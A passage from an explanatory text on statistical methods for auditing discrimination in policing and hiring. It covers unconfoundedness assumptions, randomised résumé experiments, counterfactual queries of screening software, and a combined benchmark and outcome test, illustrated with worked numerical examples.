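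*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* also provides bounds and a correction for this bias, and replicates earlier findings to show that the usual estimator can severely understate discrimination or miss it entirely. The bounds depend on the severity of discrimination in police stops, which researchers must estimate from other data. The later *Erratum* and *Corrigendum*, which concern the description of one result and the value used for that severity, are worth checking before quoting the article's figures.

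Researchers can still study the later decision if there is unconfoundedness among the people who reached it, a condition that Gaebler and colleagues set for prosecutors and call subset ignorability. If the police records included how suspicious each person was, we could compare force within each level of suspicion, without data on the people officers ignored. The differences are 6 and 3 percentage points, and averaged over all 600 people stopped, Black people are 4 points more likely to face force. Gaebler and colleagues add that almost all causal studies rely on some version of this condition, because studies rarely cover a whole population.

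The disagreement is mostly about what the records contain. An officer in the street reacts to behaviour that may never be recorded, so Knox and colleagues' warning is hard to dismiss. A prosecutor works largely from a written file that a researcher can also read, which makes the condition more believable. Even when the condition holds, the estimate leaves out the harm done by the extra stops. In the example, officers used force on 60 of the 1,000 Black people they saw and 35 of the 1,000 white people, a gap of 2.5 percentage points that an analysis of stops alone can't measure.

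### Randomised applications

An experiment can remove the problem of hidden causes. An auditor could write 1,000 realistic CVs, put a man's name on a random half and a woman's name on the rest, and send them to the invented employer. The licence would then be about equally common in both halves. If the employer cares only about experience and the licence, the expected gap is zero. If the 15-point estimate is right and the CVs have the same mix of experience as the real applicants, the gap should be about 15 points, with a standard error of about 3.

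One employer would probably notice 1,000 invented applicants, so researchers usually spread them over many employers. A paper at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence used 40,208 randomised résumés. If these were split evenly between two groups and about 15 percent of applicants received a callback, the standard error of the difference in callback rates would be less than 0.4 percentage points. But such an average describes a labour market, and can't show whether a particular employer discriminates unless that employer received enough of the applications.

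The experiment also measures a narrower effect than many auditors want. It usually ends with the callback, so it misses bias in interviews and pay. Its result depends on the names, which can also suggest age or social class. It also tests how employers respond now, but a legal complaint often concerns decisions they made years ago.

### Changing the attribute in a system that can be queried

If software makes the decision, the auditor can submit the same application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. This gives both potential outcomes for a single applicant, at least for the software's decision, and unmeasured causes can't bias the comparison because every other input stays the same. The auditor should use the version of the software that made the original decisions, and repeat each query if the output varies from run to run.

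An audit that changes applicants' data measures only the effect of what the auditor changed. Suppose a screening tool has no field for sex but is 25 percentage points more likely to recommend applicants who list a team sport, and 60 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women list one. Changing an applicant's sex in the employer's database does not affect the tool's recommendation, but the difference in listed sports creates a gap of 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points, between men and women. The auditor could change the sport as well, but would then have to justify treating it as part of the difference between men and women.

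Querying the software also misses bias elsewhere in the hiring process. A recruiter may overrule the recommendation more often for women, and a biased advertisement may have kept women from applying. The test can therefore show that the software responds to sex, but a result of zero doesn't rule out discrimination by the employer.

### Comparing decisions with their results

Another check uses what happened after the decision. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) combines two older tests that are unreliable on their own. The benchmark test compares how often each group gets the decision, and the outcome test compares how well those decisions turned out in each group. For example, if the women an employer hires do better than the men, the employer may have held women to a higher standard.

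Suppose the invented employer hired 25 percent of female applicants and 50 percent of male applicants, and finds a year later that 80 percent of the women it hired and 70 percent of the men are performing well. Both tests point to discrimination against women. Gaebler and Goel prove that, under one assumption, at least one of the tests must be right, so when they agree, their shared conclusion is correct. The auditor doesn't need to know about the licence or anything else the employer considered.

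The assumption is that if we sort applicants from the lowest to the highest chance of success, the ratio of women to men either rises throughout or falls throughout. Under this assumption, if the employer used the same standard for everyone, the group with more promising applicants would have both the higher hiring rate and the better results. A group with a lower hiring rate and better results must therefore have faced a higher standard.

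Gaebler and Goel find that the assumption holds approximately in data on lending, education and criminal justice, and that moderate violations do little harm. They applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found evidence of widespread racial discrimination.

Larger violations can produce a false accusation. Suppose an employer hires everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of performing well:

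| Chance of performing well | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 90% | 0% | 25% |

Suppose an employer hires half the men, of whom 60 percent do well, and a quarter of the women, of whom 90 percent do well. The benchmark test, which compares hiring rates, and the outcome test, which compares the performance of those hired, both point to discrimination against women, even though the employer applied the same standard to everyone. Here the ratio of women to men falls and then rises as applicants' chances of doing well increase, which violates the assumption that it moves in only one direction. An auditor would find this hard to detect from the employer's records, because they don't show how the rejected applicants would have performed. The performance ratings also have to be fair. If managers underrate women, the hired women's results will look worse than they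 are, and the outcome test can miss that women were held to a higher standard.
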